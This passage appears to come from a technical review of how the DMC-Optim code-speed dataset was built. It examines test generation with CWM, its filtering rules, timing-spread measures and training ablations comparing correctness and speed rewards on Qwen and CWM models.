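For each problem, a fine-tuned version of CWM, Meta's 32-billion-parameter model for code, reads the statement and one correct human solution, then writes a Python class with separate functions for edge cases, small inputs, large inputs and inputs like the samples. The team collects ten classes per problem. To make correctness tests, the software calls the functions for edge cases, small inputs and sample-like inputs five times each, which gives 15 inputs per class. To make speed tests, it calls the function for large inputs instead of the one for small inputs.

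The software then runs up to ten human solutions on the 15 inputs. It keeps the inputs only if at least two solutions print the same output on all 15. This agreement filter is much looser than AlphaCode's, and the pipeline has no validator. About three in four classes passed, which produced 430,215 correctness tests and 352,740 speed tests.

The table shows how many problems remained after each step.

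| Step | Problems left |
|---|---|
| CodeContests at the start | 12,275 |
| Remove overlaps with benchmarks and unclear statements | 11,468 |
| Require both correct and wrong Python solutions | 6,706 |
| Rerun the solutions on the original tests | 3,928 |
| Add new correctness tests and filter | 3,061 |
| Require both kinds of new test after all filtering | 2,723 |
| Require speed tests with varied running times | 1,302 |

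Most of the reduction to 2,723 problems happened before the team generated any tests. Rerunning the solutions removed 41% of the problems that reached that step. The cause may be the same as in Wang and colleagues' audit, where the CodeContests tests rejected nearly all correct programs on about 39% of problems.

### When a correct program fails a new test

If a new test fails a program labelled correct, the test may be at fault, because its input breaks the precondition or is too large for a correctness test. The label may also be wrong, because the program has a bug that the contest site missed. Or the problem may be unsuitable, because it allows several right answers and DMC-Optim has no checkers.

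Chambon and colleagues decide between these explanations mostly by counting how many programs pass or fail. They drop a correctness test if more than 20% of the correct programs run out of time on it, or if more than 40% crash or print a different output. They limit how many tests can be dropped so that this step doesn't empty a suite. They then discard any program labelled correct that still fails, and any program labelled wrong that now passes. Finally, they drop the whole problem if it has lost more than a quarter of its correct programs, if fewer than five correct programs are left, or if more than 5% of the wrong programs still pass.

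Counting, like AlphaCode's filter, does little to protect unusual programs. If an invalid input crashes 15% of the correct programs, the test stays and those programs are no longer labelled correct. The problem stays in the dataset too, because fewer than a quarter of its correct programs lose that label.

For speed tests, the team accepts a test even if up to 90% of the correct programs time out on it. A test that only the faster programs finish is useful for ranking, unless almost no programs finish it.

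The team randomly sampled 300 problems to find out what the new correctness tests do before any filtering. The pipeline had produced new tests for 257 of them.

| Average over 257 problems | Original tests | With the new tests |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong programs accepted | 8.27% | 2.11% |
| Correct programs accepted | 99.99% | 89.98% |
| Problems that accept more than 5% of wrong programs | 81 | 27 |

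The new tests caught about three quarters of the wrong programs that had passed, but they also rejected one in ten correct programs. *J*, the TPR minus the false positive rate, fell from 0.92 to 0.88, so by that measure the unfiltered tests made the suites slightly worse. But the comparison unfairly favors the original tests, which accept 99.99% of the correct programs only because the team had already removed those that failed. Some of the supposedly correct programs that the new tests rejected also have real bugs.

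With the new tests, 123 of the 257 problems lost no correct programs. Among the other 134, the median loss was 6.4 percentage points, but 20 problems lost more than half of their correct programs.

The team also studied a smaller set of 50 problems and inspected some of them by hand. The numbers in the first column identify the problems in the dataset.

| Problem | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs accepted | Finding |
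|---|---|---|---|
| 103 | 33% → 0% | 100% → 98% | Three programs labelled correct had bugs |
| 20 | 0% → 0% | 100% → 93% | The tests were valid and exposed real bugs |
| 77 | 20% → 3% | 100% → 81% | A hard problem with details that the original tests missed |
| 97 | 28% → 0% | 100% → 48% | An input broke the precondition |
| 86 | 7% → 0.1% | 100% → 48% | Several inputs broke it in subtler ways |
| 67 | 5% → 0% | 100% → 12% | The inputs were too large for most correct programs |
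| 88 | 2% → 0% | 100% → 18% | The tests still rejected most correct programs after filtering |

If the team had always trusted the labels, they would have thrown away the valid tests for problem 20, but always trusting the tests would have meant discarding 13 of the 25 correct programs for problem 97, apparently because of an invalid input. In problem 88, only two of the 11 correct programs passed all the new tests. Since only two solutions have to agree on an output, a small minority may have set the expected answers there.

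On two other problems, 13 and 49, the added tests rejected only correct programs, because the original tests had already rejected every wrong program in the dataset. The new tests rejected 35 of the 46 correct programs for problem 13 and 251 of the 332 for problem 49. The limit on lost programs is meant to remove such problems.

The limits can remove good problems too. In problem 293 of the larger sample, more than half of the 1,233 wrong programs passed the original tests. The new tests reduced that share to 5.03% without rejecting any of the 192 correct programs. But the limit is 5%, so the problem would still be dropped.

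The pipeline failed to generate new tests for ten of the 50 problems. On four of these ten, between 12% and 61% of the wrong programs passed the original tests, so the team had to drop those four problems.

These measurements describe the tests before filtering. The finished dataset has no comparable figures, and they can't be computed from its own programs because the pipeline removed every program whose label disagreed with the filtered tests.

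### How much the running times vary

A problem can support a speed reward only if its tests ask for different amounts of work. To check this, Chambon and colleagues average each test's running time over the correct human solutions. They then calculate

spread = (upper quartile − lower quartile) / median

of these averages, and require at least 0.3. If five tests average 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.14 and 0.30 seconds, the quartiles are 0.08 and 0.14, and the spread is 0.06/0.10 = 0.6. If every test takes 0.065 seconds, it is zero.

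| | Original tests | New correctness tests | Speed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean running time | 0.088 s | 0.137 s | 0.334 s |
| Median | 0.065 s | 0.066 s | 0.099 s |
| 95th percentile | 0.145 s | 0.407 s | 1.296 s |
| Tests over 1 second | 0.4% | 1.5% | 6.9% |
| Problems with enough spread | At most 3.8% | 15.2% | 48.2% |

The last row covers 2,423 problems. The running times come from the 1,000 training problems. The team selected these because their speed tests had enough spread, so the difference would probably be smaller across all the problems.

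Chambon and colleagues treat the 48.2% as problems on which running time can separate correct programs, but the formula compares tests rather than programs. If all the inputs for a problem have the maximum size, they may all take about the same time, so the spread is near zero even if a fast program needs 0.1 seconds per test and a slow one needs 2 seconds. Conversely, the spread may be large because the tests vary widely in size, even if every correct program uses the same algorithm. Slow inputs such as the chain-shaped tree in the HardTests section also hardly affect the quartiles, and therefore the spread, if they make up less than a quarter of the tests.

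The team chose not to measure the spread between human programs because that spread depends on which programs people happened to submit. This is reasonable, but how well the tests separate programs in the selected problems remains unknown.

The speed tests seem to vary mostly in length. Of the 2,423 problems, 1,169 have enough spread to check this, and for 863 of those, running time rises almost in a straight line with the number of characters in the test (a correlation of at least 0.9). Such tests may miss a program that is slow only on inputs with an unusual structure.

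Many tests are also still so short that small timing errors matter. To rank a new program, Chambon and colleagues compare its running times with stored times for human solutions, which they adjust for changes in the speed of the service. When they reduced the adjusted human times by about 15 milliseconds in one experiment, the share of programs that were both correct and among the fastest 10% fell from 38.8% to 1.2% for a CWM model trained only for correctness. The models trained for speed stayed ahead of it throughout, so comparisons between models are more reliable than the absolute scores.

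### Training without the spread

To test whether the spread matters in training, the team used each of four rewards to train Qwen 2.5 7B on three sets of 1,000 problems: one in which every problem had enough spread, one in which 478 did, and one in which none did. The table shows the percentage of programs that, after 5,000 training steps, were correct and ranked among the fastest 30% of human solutions.

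| Reward | All with spread | Mixed | None with spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 9.3 | 8.9 | 8.3 |
| Time limit, using tests that average under 2 seconds | 10.4 | 9.6 | 9.3 |
| Half-second limit, without very long tests | 9.5 | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| Rank among the fastest 30% | 16.1 | 13.3 | 9.1 |

The ranked reward is given only to correct programs whose running times place them in the top 30%. Performance with this reward fell by 7 points when none of the problems had enough spread. Repeated runs suggest that a difference of about 1.8 points between two single runs at this stage could be due to chance. The drop for the ranked reward is well above that, but the drops for the other rewards are not.

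All the evaluation problems have enough spread, so training on similar problems might help with any reward. In the correctness row, this effect appears small, at about one point. Ranking adds 6.8 points over the correctness reward on problems with spread, but only 0.8 on problems without it.

### What the inputs contribute

The paper's headline result is that the share of programs that are correct and in the faster half of human solutions rose from 18.0% to 31.3% for Qwen 2.5 7B, and from 30.7% to 50.4% for CWM. Those gains come from the whole training recipe, including the ranked reward and the timing service. Here are the results for the 7B model after 10,000 steps, in percent:

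| Tests | Reward | Correct | Correct and in fastest 50% | Correct and in fastest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Correctness only | 43.5 | 18.0 | 7.7 |
| Original | Shorter running time | 44.9 | 18.9 | 8.3 |
| New | Correctness only | 46.9 | 20.6 | 9.3 |
| New | Shorter running time | 43.1 | 21.7 | 10.9 |
| New | Rank among the fastest 30% | 46.2 | 31.3 | 19.1 |

In the "fastest 50%" column, the new tests alone add 2.6 of the 13.3 points. Rewarding shorter running time, without comparing programs with human solutions, adds about one more point, and the ranked reward adds the rest. The ranked reward was nearly useless on problems without spread, so most of its contribution also depends on having suitable inputs, and the 2.6 points understate their effect. None of the runs in the table combines the ranked reward with the original tests.

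The new tests raised correctness on DMC-Optim for all three models in the study but slightly lowered it on LiveCodeBench. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the LiveCodeBench score fell from 44.2% to 42.1%. That evaluation had no time limit, so speed did not affect the scores. Drops of one or two points could be chance, but the improvement in correctness did not extend to these outside problems.

To measure the improvement in speed, Chambon and colleagues compared the median correct program from each trained model with the median from a model trained on the original tests. The table shows how often the first program was faster, excluding ties.

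| Training | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 32B | CWM 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| New correctness tests, correctness reward | 58% | 69% | 73% |
| Speed tests added, correctness reward | 62% | 73% | 69% |
| Speed tests added, ranked reward | 69% | 73% | 83% |

By this measure, training with better correctness tests produces faster code even without a reward for speed, perhaps because some of the tests catch slow programs. The large inputs and the ranked reward add less than they do on DMC-Optim, and for Qwen 2.5 32B the ranked reward adds almost nothing.

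The kinds of improvement may also depend on the inputs. A language model compared the fastest programs from the speed-trained CWM with those from the same model trained only for correctness, and classified 174 pairs. In 47%, the speed-trained model's program was faster because it read input or printed output more efficiently, and in another 34% because of small savings such as tighter loops. Its program had better complexity, meaning that its running time grows more slowly with the size of the input, in only 13%. A long input takes time to read whatever the algorithm, so a suite whose tests differ mainly in length rewards faster reading on every problem. Inputs like WEDGE's, which slow programs down through their structure, would make the reward depend more on the choice of algorithm.
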